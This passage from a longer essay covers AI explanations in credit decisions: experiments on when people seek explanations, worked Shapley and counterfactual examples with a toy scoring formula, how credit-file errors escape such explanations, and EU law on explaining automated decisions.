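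Some people skip explanations more innocently, because they misjudge when an explanation would help. Chan tested this in a second experiment, registered as *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), with a planned 1,000 participants. This experiment did not involve discrimination. Each participant had to predict whether a past applicant had repaid a loan. An AI had labelled the applicant high risk, and participants could buy a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label.

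Chan asked participants to name the most they would pay for that line. A random draw then set the price, and participants bought the line at that price only if it was no higher than the amount they had named. This standard method gives people no reason to overstate or understate what they would pay.

After the first bid, participants received a free private note revealing that the applicant's two-year employment gap was due to an accredited training programme. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant the person had been dismissed. The note therefore gave participants a reason to distrust the label only if the gap had produced it, and they could find out from the explanation whether it had.

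Some invented numbers show why the explanation should be more useful after the note. Suppose that only 30% of people with a high-risk label repay, whatever the reason for the label. Without the note, a participant's best guess is that the applicant defaulted. She will be right 70% of the time, and the explanation can't improve on this because nothing it could reveal would change her guess. Now suppose the note arrives and there is an even chance that the gap caused the label. If it did, the label was a mistake and the applicant had an 80% chance of repaying. If it did not, the chance is still 30%. Without the explanation, her best guess is that the applicant repaid, which will be right only 55% of the time. With it, she can guess "repaid" if the gap caused the label and "defaulted" if it did not, and be right 75% of the time.

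Participants' bids instead fell by 25.6% after the note, perhaps because they felt they now knew enough. When Chan first explained the two possible cases to people in a short tutorial, their bids rose by 23.7%. Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, so some of the fall could reflect a loss of interest by the second round. But the people who had the tutorial bid in the same order, and a loss of interest would not explain why their bids rose.

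This position is common among end users. The loan officer often has information about the applicant that the model lacks, from a conversation or a letter in the file. She is then one of the few people who could use an explanation to make a better decision, but Chan's result suggests that she may not realise this. She may therefore not ask for an explanation, even if she is conscientious and has nothing to hide.

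### Answering to an audience with unknown views

Psychologists who study how accountability changes people's thinking usually define it as the expectation of having to justify a judgement to somebody. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four controversial issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised some participants anonymity and told the others to expect a taped conversation in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. Some of those expecting a conversation learned that the other person was liberal, some that the person was conservative, and some nothing about the person's views.

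Participants also wrote down their private thoughts, either before or after taking a position, and the researchers scored these thoughts for complexity. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric got a lower score than someone who wrote that certain crimes deserve the death penalty but also worried about executing an innocent person.

People who knew their audience's views shifted their own views towards them. People who did not know the audience's views and had not yet committed to a position thought in more complex ways and anticipated objections. Those who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it. Every accountable participant knew from the start that the conversation was coming, so the experiment shows the effect of prior commitment but does not isolate the effect of announcing accountability late. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider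 research in 1999 and concluded that self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know.

Participants in the 1989 experiment had no explanations to consult, but it seems reasonable to expect that someone trying to anticipate objections will look for information that might support those objections. If the lender's head of credit knows that the regulator only ever asks for the model's average accuracy, she will learn the average and may stop there. If she doesn't know whether the regulator will ask about job-changers, older applicants or a particular refusal, she has a reason to look into all of them.

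Because of the effect of commitment, it matters when she examines the model. Before the lender buys it, a worrying explanation can still lead her to choose another. A year later, she has recommended the model to the board and used it to refuse thousands of people, so the same explanation casts doubt on her own judgement. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Questioning her harder at that stage may therefore make her better at defending the model without improving her understanding of it.

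### Answering for the process or for the outcome

The subject of the questions also matters. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) compares two ways of judging intelligence analysts. *Outcome accountability* judges analysts by whether their forecasts came true, and *process accountability* by how they reached those forecasts. A loan officer is accountable for outcomes if her bonus depends on how many of her borrowers default. She is accountable for process if a reviewer checks whether she compared the score with the applicant's file and had a reason for following it.

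Outcome accountability leaves people free to find their own methods, but they may improve the measured result instead of the work. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of the food company H. J. Heinz, which paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. Managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services before receiving them, at a cost to the firm as a whole.

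A loan officer who answers only for defaults has an even simpler way to protect herself, which is to refuse every borderline applicant. Suppose she has 100 of them, 70 of whom would repay, and she can't tell which. Refusing them all avoids the 30 defaults she would get by approving them all, but it also denies loans to 70 people who would have repaid. Tetlock and Mellers argue more generally that accountability only changes the mix of errors unless it also improves people's ability to tell the cases apart. An explanation might improve that ability, for example by showing that a harmless employment gap had lowered someone's score, but an officer who can protect herself by refusing everyone doesn't need one.

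Process accountability gives the loan officer a more direct reason to open the explanation, since a reviewer may ask what she made of it. But the process can become a ritual. Staff can focus on convincing superiors that they are careful, and an officer can click on an explanation without reading it, much like the companies that treated explainability as a box to tick. Tetlock and Mellers suggest experimenting with mixtures of process and outcome accountability. They mention a banking system that rewards traders for returns but lets the bank dismiss someone who made too much money by breaking its rules on risk. A lender could similarly pay officers for loans that are repaid, but only if they can give an acceptable reason for each decision.

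No group in Chan's experiment had to defend how it made decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether process accountability would have made people open more explanations. The repayment bonus resembles outcome accountability, and it made people look at explanations less.

### Answering to outsiders

*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) found that having to justify a figure to somebody outside the organisation sometimes made people rely more on an algorithm. The experiment was meant to shed light on managers, but the participants were 410 online workers. Each estimated the value of a house, received advice that was 6% lower, and then gave a final estimate. Some were deciding whether to sell, while others were reporting the value on a loan application, which a loan officer would check. The advice came from a human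 estate agent or an algorithm, and half the participants were told that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate to within $5,000.

Aghazadeh and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). When they had no information about the algorithm's accuracy, people deciding whether to sell moved 0.53 of the way, and people reporting to a lender moved 0.72. Someone who first valued the house at $300,000 and received advice of $282,000 would therefore lower their estimate by about $9,500 when deciding whether to sell and about $13,000 when reporting to a lender. Aghazadeh and colleagues think people value an algorithm's apparent objectivity when others will examine their figures. In a follow-up experiment, people aiming to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than people aiming to be accurate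 did.

Among people who reported to outsiders, stating the accuracy rate raised reliance on the human adviser from 0.58 to 0.79, but reliance on the algorithm stayed about the same, at 0.70. Among people deciding whether to sell, it raised reliance on the algorithm to 0.65. One possible explanation is that people who expect scrutiny notice that a 90% accuracy rate also means some errors, and forgive errors less when an algorithm makes them.

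The evidence for this pattern is not strong. The statistical test within the algorithm groups was only marginally significant, and people who reported to a lender felt only slightly more pressure to justify themselves (3.82 versus 3.44 on a seven-point scale). The experiment also measured reliance and offered participants no explanations. But it suggests how accountability could lower the demand for understanding. If an outsider will accept "the algorithm said so" as an objective reason, the person who gives it has less need to know whether the algorithm was right.

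Officials have blamed an algorithm's complexity even when the algorithm was fairly simple. Nussberger and colleagues describe an allocation of Covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Those in charge blamed "a very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

### Passing the decision on

Some people prefer to leave decisions to others, a tendency psychologists call *buckpassing*. One questionnaire measures it with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave this questionnaire to 810 volunteers and then asked them to sort food facts from myths. For each statement, participants could look at ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation. To raise the stakes, the researchers asked them to imagine they were preparing a pamphlet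 for a children's health organisation.

People with a stronger tendency to pass the buck were more likely to look at the AI's verdict, spent less time on its explanation, and reported relying more on the AI. People who usually gather information carefully before deciding spent more time on the explanations. These are correlations with personal habits, and Mei and colleagues did not vary how accountable anyone was. Still, the buckpassers resemble Chan's participants with the repayment bonus, who also wanted the prediction more and the explanation less. Their motives were probably different, since people judging food facts had no profit from discrimination that they might prefer not to know about.

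An organisation can also shift responsibility away from people by describing an AI system as an employee. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises an experiment with more than 1,200 managers, some of whom saw an AI system described this way. Those managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the accountability for errors to individual people and 8 points more to the AI. The experiment did not measure interest in explanations, but a manager who holds the AI responsible has little reason to check its reasoning.

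### Which kinds of accountability raise the demand

None of these experiments compared several kinds of accountability and counted who opened the explanation, so any ranking involves some guesswork. Accountability is most likely to raise demand for explanations when people expect, before choosing a model, that they will have to explain how they chose it to someone whose questions are hard to predict. The financial firms with internal audits were fairly close to this situation. Doctors may also face such questions from patients, which could be why the NHS doctors worried about explaining alerts when most of the intensive care staff did not.

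Pay that depends on results seems to be the kind of accountability most likely to discourage people from seeking explanations, at least where an explanation might reveal something shameful. Where it wouldn't, Chan found hardly any difference between the two bonuses. The effect of accountability to an audience with known preferences is harder to predict. If a hospital's board is known to want explanations, doctors will probably provide them, but they may choose the ones the board will like.

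A lender could avoid some of this by showing the explanation with every score, so officers don't have to ask for it, and by teaching them when their own knowledge makes it useful. Chan's brief tutorial reversed the fall in what people would pay. But the lender makes its money when borrowers repay, so its managers have much the same motive as Chan's participants to leave the explanation closed. A regulator or a court may have to require these measures.

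## What an explanation of an error has to contain

A loan officer can open every explanation and still not learn why the lender wrongly refused somebody. The explanations in Chan's experiments described the basis for an AI's rating. Such an explanation can accurately report that the AI used a detail even when that detail is false.

An applicant who asks a lender "Why did you refuse me?" may want to know what caused the model's output, what made that output wrong, or what justified the lender in acting on it. Suppose her credit file shows three missed payments, but two of them belong to another woman with the same name. The three missed payments caused the low score. The score was wrong because somebody put the other woman's payments in her file. The lender's justification might be that the file came from a reputable credit bureau and nobody had questioned it. The lender could truthfully tell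 her the cause and the justification without anyone noticing that the file was wrong.

Mittelstadt and colleagues mention Biran and McKeown's similar 2014 distinction between how a system arrived at a prediction and why anyone should believe it. Neither question covers why a prediction was wrong, which is what people want to know after a mistake.

Sometimes the cause of an output is enough to show what went wrong. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) describes an image classifier that should tell cows from camels but fails on new pictures because it ignores the animal and distinguishes meadows from deserts. Anyone who learns this understands the failures, because a cow in a desert is obviously still a cow. But nobody at the lender knows how many payments the applicant missed, so learning what the model relied on will not help them in the same way.

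### What the law usually asks

Doshi-Velez and colleagues studied when American law requires people to explain their decisions. They found that such an explanation typically has to show whether and how certain facts affected the result. They think an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why similar-looking cases came out differently or different-looking cases came out the same.

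A list of the main factors can confirm that a judge considered a child's interests in a custody case. When a factor has both proper and improper uses, such as race in college admissions, it helps to ask whether that factor was decisive. Comparing similar cases can show whether a bank relies on income more heavily for some applicants than for others.

A lender can answer all of these without seeing inside its model, by changing the inputs and watching the output. If it changes only an applicant's race and the decision changes, race played a role. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider this legally sufficient when the role was improper, and leave it to the company to find out whether the training data or the algorithm caused the problem. That makes sense for discrimination, where using race is itself the wrong. But a missed payment is a proper reason to lower a score, so knowing that it lowered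 this one doesn't show that anything went wrong.

### The other woman's missed payments

Suppose the lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands of dollars − 5 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

The debt ratio is the share of income that goes on repaying debts. The lender approves anyone who scores −1.0 or above. The average applicant earns $40,000, has a debt ratio of 0.30 and has missed 0.5 payments, for a score of 1.6 − 1.5 − 0.4 = −0.3. Our applicant earns $35,000, has a debt ratio of 0.30 and, according to her file, has missed three payments. She scores 1.4 − 1.5 − 2.4 = −2.5, and the lender refuses her. She had in fact missed only one payment, and with the correct figure she would have scored −0.9 and got the loan.

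To find the main factors, the lender can compare the applicant with the average applicant and multiply each difference by its weight in the formula.

| Input | Average applicant | This applicant | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 35 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| Debt ratio | 0.30 | 0.30 | −5 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 3 | −0.8 | −2.0 |

The contributions add up to −2.2, the gap between her score and the average. Missed payments account for nearly all of it.

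These contributions are also her *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they are used to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. To calculate them here, one starts with the average applicant, swaps in this applicant's details one at a time, and notes how much each swap changes the score. The changes can depend on the order of the swaps, so one averages them over every possible order (six for three inputs). In this formula the order makes no difference, because going from 0.5 to 3 missed payments lowers the score by 2.0 whatever the applicant's income is. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) gives the general rule, weight times difference from the average, for linear models with independent inputs.

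Real inputs are rarely independent. For example, people who miss payments may also tend to have more debt. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of handling this. The *interventional* method changes each input separately and ignores the connections between them, so it gives the figures in the table. The *observational* method measures how each new detail about a person changes their expected score.

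Suppose people with three missed payments have an average debt ratio of 0.40, people with a debt ratio of 0.30 have missed 0.5 payments on average, and income is unrelated to either. Someone who first learns of her three missed payments will expect a high debt ratio. Learning that it is only 0.30 then raises the expected score by 0.5. If they learn the debt ratio first, it doesn't change the expected score. Averaged over the possible orders, missed payments contribute −2.25 and the debt ratio contributes +0.25, even though her debt ratio is exactly average.

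Chen and colleagues think the choice between the interventional and observational methods depends on whether one wants to learn about the model or about the world, and they recommend the interventional method to a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan. They tested both methods on loans from the lending site LendingClub, setting each applicant's most important features to the average one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the interventional values to rank the features. The observational method can even give credit to a feature the model never uses, as it did for body mass index in another of their tests, on a model of mortality.

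The contributions also depend on whom the lender compares her with. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the official commentary on US credit rules suggests comparing an applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed earn $30,000 on average, have a debt ratio of 0.26 and have missed one payment, which gives a score of −0.9. Compared with them, our applicant's income contributes +0.2, her debt ratio −0.2 and her missed payments −1.6. Her debt ratio replaces her income as the second reason for refusing her. Missed payments are still the main reason, so the choice of comparison does little harm here, but it could matter a lot to someone with no single dominant problem.

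### What would have changed the result

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose telling people what would have led to a different result. In one of their examples, an applicant who earned £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. Our applicant's counterfactual explanation is that the lender would have approved her if her file had shown at most one missed payment. With two, the lender would still have rejected her, because her score would have been −1.7.

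She could also have got the loan with three missed payments if she had earned $72,500 or had no debt repayments. Fewer missed payments would therefore have been sufficient for approval, but not necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a kind of sufficient reason.

Wachter and colleagues prefer the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but a missed payment and a thousand dollars of income have no obvious common scale. Barocas and colleagues note that the usual methods set the scale by how widely each feature varies in the data. One lender might then treat an extra year in a job as equal to $5,000 of income and another as equal to $10,000, so they could give the same person different explanations.

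Some researchers also want counterfactuals to work as advice, so they design their methods to leave out changes a person can't make. Our applicant cannot undo a missed payment, so such a method could advise her to earn $72,500 and never mention the missed payments that are not hers. Barocas and colleagues similarly worry that looking for whatever is easiest to change might conceal that a decision depended on something like race.

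The contributions and the counterfactual are both faithful explanations, since the formula really did subtract 2.4 points for the missed payments and really would have approved her with one. Neither reveals that the record is false. Wachter and colleagues are careful about this. They say that a counterfactual describes only what a system "believes", much as somebody might trust a person for being a Capricorn. Nor is the model's complexity to blame, because the whole formula fits on one line. (With an opaque model, the explanation might misdescribe the model as well.)

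Both explanations at least show where to look. Wachter and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know which records mattered might have to check tens of thousands of items for mistakes. Our applicant probably remembers roughly how many payments she has missed and would be surprised to read "three", but the lender has to tell her the number. Barocas and colleagues observe that creditors' reasons tend to be vague, and if the letter only mentions "missed payments", she may well accept it, because she did miss one.

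*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a loan officer could check a model's recommendation by looking at similar people from the data. Our applicant would be compared with people who had missed about three payments, and if many of them had defaulted, the refusal would look even better founded. A comparison with an approved applicant who has the same income and debts but only one missed payment would be more useful, though mainly to the applicant, who could reply that she too had missed only one.

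### From the output to the error

To explain the error, the lender has to identify what was wrong and show that the decision would have been different without it. Here, the file should have shown one missed payment, and if it had, she would have got the loan. If the file also misspelled her street, that would be a fault, but it would not explain the refusal, because correcting it would not have changed the decision.

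Mistakes like this are common. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) describes "mixed files", which contain information about other people with similar names and Social Security numbers. It cites a US Federal Trade Commission study that found verified errors in the credit reports of one in five consumers. One in 20 consumers had an error serious enough to get them refused credit or charged more for it.

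The applicant can say that the payments are not hers, but most of the proof is in other people's records. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 3.9 million complaints about the three largest credit bureaus between January 2024 and June 2025 (*Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints*, 2025). Some came through credit repair companies, so they may not all concern genuine errors. Around 90% of consumers said they had already disputed the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, so consumers and bureaus often disagreed even about whether there had been a dispute. ProPublica (2026) found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 and less than 1% the following year. It seems unlikely that complaints became that much less justified in a year.

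Whether the lender was justified in relying on the file is a separate question. A lender can reasonably rely on credit files for most applicants even if one in 20 contains a serious error, but that is a poor reason to ignore an applicant who says hers is wrong. *Nationwide accused of wrongly linking driver to his father's claims* (Romero, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which a driver says the insurer Nationwide supplied the wrong claims history for him and failed to correct it after three disputes. If he is right, Nationwide might have had an excuse for the error before the first dispute, but its failure to correct the error after the third would be hard to excuse.

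### Other places where the error could lie

The fault could also arise after the credit bureau has collected correct records. For three weeks in 2022, Equifax supplied wrong credit scores because some of its scoring models used a fixed date instead of the current one (National Mortgage News, *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*). Equifax said at the time that the vast majority of scores had not shifted (Singhal, *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*, 2022). In August 2026, it agreed to pay $100 million to settle a lawsuit over the fault (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, 2026). The plaintiffs alleged that the fault had also altered some of the "credit attributes" that Equifax reported to others (Orrick, *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA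 class settlement*, 2026). A lender that fed wrong attributes into its own model could have calculated every input's contribution correctly and still had no way to notice the error.

Now suppose all three missed payments really are our applicant's and the formula receives the right figures. She scores −2.5 as before, but she would have repaid the loan. The fault might then be in the training data. Perhaps someone at the provider had recorded loans as defaults when people had repaid them late, which made missed payments seem to predict default more strongly than they do. Suppose training on the correct records would have given missed payments a weight of −0.25 instead of −0.8 and left the other weights unchanged. She would then have scored −0.85, and the lender would have approved her.

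The weights might instead be right and the cut-off wrong. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $9,000 on each default, and that 92 of every 100 people who score around −2.5 repay. Lending to 100 of them would earn $92,000 and lose $72,000, so the lender is turning away profitable customers. It may have copied the cut-off of −1.0 from an older product on which defaults cost more. The contributions would not show this error, because they explain the score and would be the same at any cut-off.

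The lender might also be using the model for people it was not built for. Suppose the provider developed it for borrowers with a monthly salary, and our applicant is a farmer who earns most of her income at harvest. She falls behind every summer and catches up every autumn, so three missed payments that may be a bad sign in a salaried borrower may mean very little in her case.

The contributions (−0.2, 0 and −2.0) and the counterfactual ("at most one missed payment") are the same in all three cases, so an investigator who has only these explanations cannot tell the cases apart.

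Finally, the officer may misread a correct output. Suppose the file correctly shows one missed payment and the model returns −0.9. The officer overlooks the minus signs, thinks 0.9 is less than 1.0, and refuses the loan. An explanation of this error has to cover why she misread the score, rather than how the model produced it. She may have been careless, or the lender may have given her a confusing screen and no training.

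| Where the fault lies | What would show it | Who holds the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The applicant's record | Her actual payment history, compared with the file | The companies that reported the payments, the credit bureau, and perhaps the applicant |
| Processing of the record | The code, and the same calculation with the fault removed | The credit bureau, or whoever runs the calculation |
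| The training data | The original repayment records, and a model retrained on corrected data | The provider |
| The cut-off | Repayment rates at each score, the cost of a default, and the reasons for choosing the cut-off | The deployer |
| A use the model was not built for | The provider's description of the intended use, and tests on the new group | The provider and the deployer |
| The officer's reading of the score | The score she saw, the decision she entered, and the instructions she had | The deployer |

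The applicant has very little of this evidence. The lender has more, but it needs another company's help to investigate the first three faults, and it can investigate the others only if somebody kept the records.

### When the model itself is opaque

Anyone can inspect the three weights in the lender's formula. In an opaque model, the cause of an error may be in a part of the computation that nobody has traced, and knowing how the model gets other answers right may be of little help in finding it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models, including the small model GPT-2. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". Researchers explain how a model performs a task like this by identifying a *circuit*, a small part of the network that seems to produce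 the answer.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the rest of the network's contributions with average values and checked whether the circuit still chose the same name as the full model. The circuits they tested matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Since there were only two names to choose from, a circuit that failed to reproduce an error gave the right answer instead. An engineer who used one of these circuits to investigate a mistake would usually find that the circuit didn't make it.

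One circuit reproduced 14.2% of the errors at first and 75.1% after Zhang and colleagues restored some of the omitted parts, with hardly any loss of agreement on correct answers. They could find much of what was missing, but only with a search aimed at the errors. The problem was not universal. On a task about documenting computer code, one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers. On some multiple-choice science questions, the gap narrowed when they compared the errors with correct answers that were equally close calls.

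### Errors with several causes, or none

Looking for a single cause can also mislead. Suppose our applicant's file contains the other woman's missed payments and also lists her debt ratio as 0.50 instead of 0.30. She scores −3.5. Correcting only the missed payments would raise her score to −1.9, and correcting only the debt ratio would raise it to −2.5, so the lender would still refuse her in either case. Correcting both would have got her the loan, but an investigator who tests one fault at a time will conclude that neither mattered.

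Small faults can also combine. If her file correctly shows one missed payment but somebody enters her income as $33,000 and her debt ratio as 0.31, she scores −1.03 and just misses the cut-off. She would have passed with either mistake alone. Calling one of them the cause would be arbitrary, and if different people made them, each can truthfully say that their mistake would have been harmless without the other.

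Other errors occur even when nothing in the process is at fault. Suppose again that all three missed payments are hers, but that only 70 of every 100 people who score −2.5 would repay. With the same profits and losses as before, lending to 100 of them would earn $70,000 from those who repay and lose $270,000 on those who don't. The lender sensibly refuses them all, even though 70 would repay. If our applicant is one of the 70, the refusal was an error in the sense that she would have repaid. The explanation is that the facts the lender had do not separate the 70 from the 30 who would not repay.

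The lender should have to rule out the other faults before it gives this explanation, because even if exactly 70% of people who score −2.5 repay, our applicant's file could still contain somebody else's missed payments.

The lender also needs evidence for the 70%. If it never lends to these people, it could approve a few at random and see how many repay. Even if the figure is right, other information such as rent records might have identified some of the 70. Whether the lender should have asked her for that information is a question about justification, and she can reasonably expect an answer even if the model worked as it should.

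## What the law requires an explanation to tell the affected person

The applicant who was refused because of another woman's missed payments wants to know what went wrong, but a lender seldom has a legal duty to tell her. It has to give her reasons for the refusal, and how much they must contain depends on what lawmakers wanted her to be able to do with them. In the European Union, the main aim is to let her contest a machine's decision. In the United States, the duty to give reasons for refusing credit is part of a law against discrimination.

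### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. CK wanted to know how, and her case eventually produced the leading European ruling on the subject, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union. It answers national courts' questions about EU law and leaves them to settle the dispute.)

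Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score showing that her credit was very good. The score seemed inconsistent with the refusal, and the Vienna court that later heard the case saw clear signs that the information was wrong. Another Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that the company broke data protection law by explaining too little. The city authorities then declined to enforce that ruling because they considered that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although it had told CK nothing new.

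When CK challenged this, the Vienna court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court asked the CJEU whether the law required all of this.

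### Enough to contest the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has consented. In these two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

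The word "meaningful" gave the CJEU limited guidance. The court noted that the Dutch version of the law uses a word closer to "useful", the Romanian version uses one closer to "relevant", and the Polish version puts more stress on importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary and relied heavily on the purpose of the right. They reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so Article 15 must give them a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

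Because of this purpose, handing over an algorithm is not enough. Someone who cannot read a complex formula gets no help from it, or from a detailed account of every step in the calculation. The CJEU required a concise and intelligible explanation from which CK could tell which of her data the company had used, and added that the complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further and says that she must also be able to understand how the company used the data. The press release isn't binding, but a company could hardly describe its principles without covering this.

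The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had sent her, she was entitled to see the real one, and the company had to explain how it had arrived at it. A plausible but inaccurate claim that it had weighted the factors equally would not be enough. The judgment does not forbid opaque models, but a lender that cannot find out what its model did with an applicant's data will struggle to describe it when she asks after being refused.

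The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation as sufficient, which would tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The CJEU did not say which change a company should pick when several would have been enough. But if the point is to let people contest a refusal, our lender should tell its applicant about the missed payments, because hearing that she needed a higher income would give her nothing to contest.

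Even that counterfactual would not correct the false record. The CJEU treated the accuracy of the data separately, under the more general Article 15 right to see and check one's own data. With both the explanation and the data, our applicant would learn that missed payments decided her case and that the lender had counted three. She could then demand a correction.

She still could not check whether the lender had described its procedure truthfully. The Vienna court had worried about this, pointing out that the right would be useless if companies could send incorrect information unnoticed. The expert's long list of other people's scores was meant to solve this, but it would have exposed those people's data to CK.

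### Secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy protected it from saying more. Austrian law supported this, since as a rule it denied people access to their data where this would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This also lets an independent body compare the company's account with what the company did.

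The conflict with secrecy may arise less often than companies fear, since the explanation does not normally have to include the formula. Our lender can tell the applicant that one missed payment would have been acceptable without revealing that each one costs 0.8 points. (A rival who collected enough of these letters could probably reconstruct so simple a formula, so the fear is not baseless.)

### When a person makes the decision

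The phone operator refused CK, but Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the refusal because of a 2023 judgment about the German scoring company SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the CJEU held in that judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when entering into or ending a contract. Otherwise a scoring company could say it had only supplied a number, and its client could say that a person had made the decision.

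The same reasoning probably applies to a lender that runs the model itself and tells its loan officers to follow a cut-off. It applies much less well to Herbert, the hiring manager who had his own reasons for favouring April and also looked at the system's ranking. If he really weighed both, his decision was not solely automated, and April may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask a deployer to explain a decision based on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The list covers sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, though Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems on it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the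 system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides this right, so its main use will be for decisions that a human helped make.

Herbert's company would therefore have to tell April what he did with her ranking, as well as which details lowered it. For example, it would have to say that he had put her in his top three and dropped her when the system disagreed. Admitting that might embarrass the company more than any account of the model, and April would then know whether to direct her complaint at the system or at Herbert.

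Article 86 does not define the "main elements", and it is unclear how much the deployer must have relied on the output. The Act's preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on it, so a company could argue that the article does not apply because its manager only glanced at the ranking. The article will often not cover patients, because a model that reads scans is normally high-risk as a medical device, and medical devices come under a different annex.

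### When Article 86 can be used

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 113 to postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. These sections contain most of the rules on high-risk systems, including the provider's duty to give deployers instructions. Article 86 is in another chapter, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that dates the amendment did not address stay the same. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026.

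An applicant probably cannot use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6 in Section 1, does not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 113 supports this reading, because it describes these systems as "classified as high-risk pursuant to Article 6(2) and Annex III". The applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which was not postponed, but this seems the weaker reading. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the leasing industry's trade body Leaseurope, tells members that systems for judging people's creditworthiness are high-risk and that the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems start on 2 December 2027.

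Many applicants will have to wait longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems that were already on the market by that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model had gone on sale or into use by then. Suppose a provider starts selling a scoring model in March 2027 and our lender buys a copy in June 2028. An applicant the lender refuses in 2029 might still have no right under Article 86 if the design is the same. Providers regularly retrain credit models on new data, and lawyers will no doubt argue about whether that is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, but the amendment sets no such deadline for private lenders.

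The GDPR rights have been in force throughout, so a refused applicant in the EU should rely on them for now and try to show that the officer who signed the refusal letter had no real influence on the decision.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

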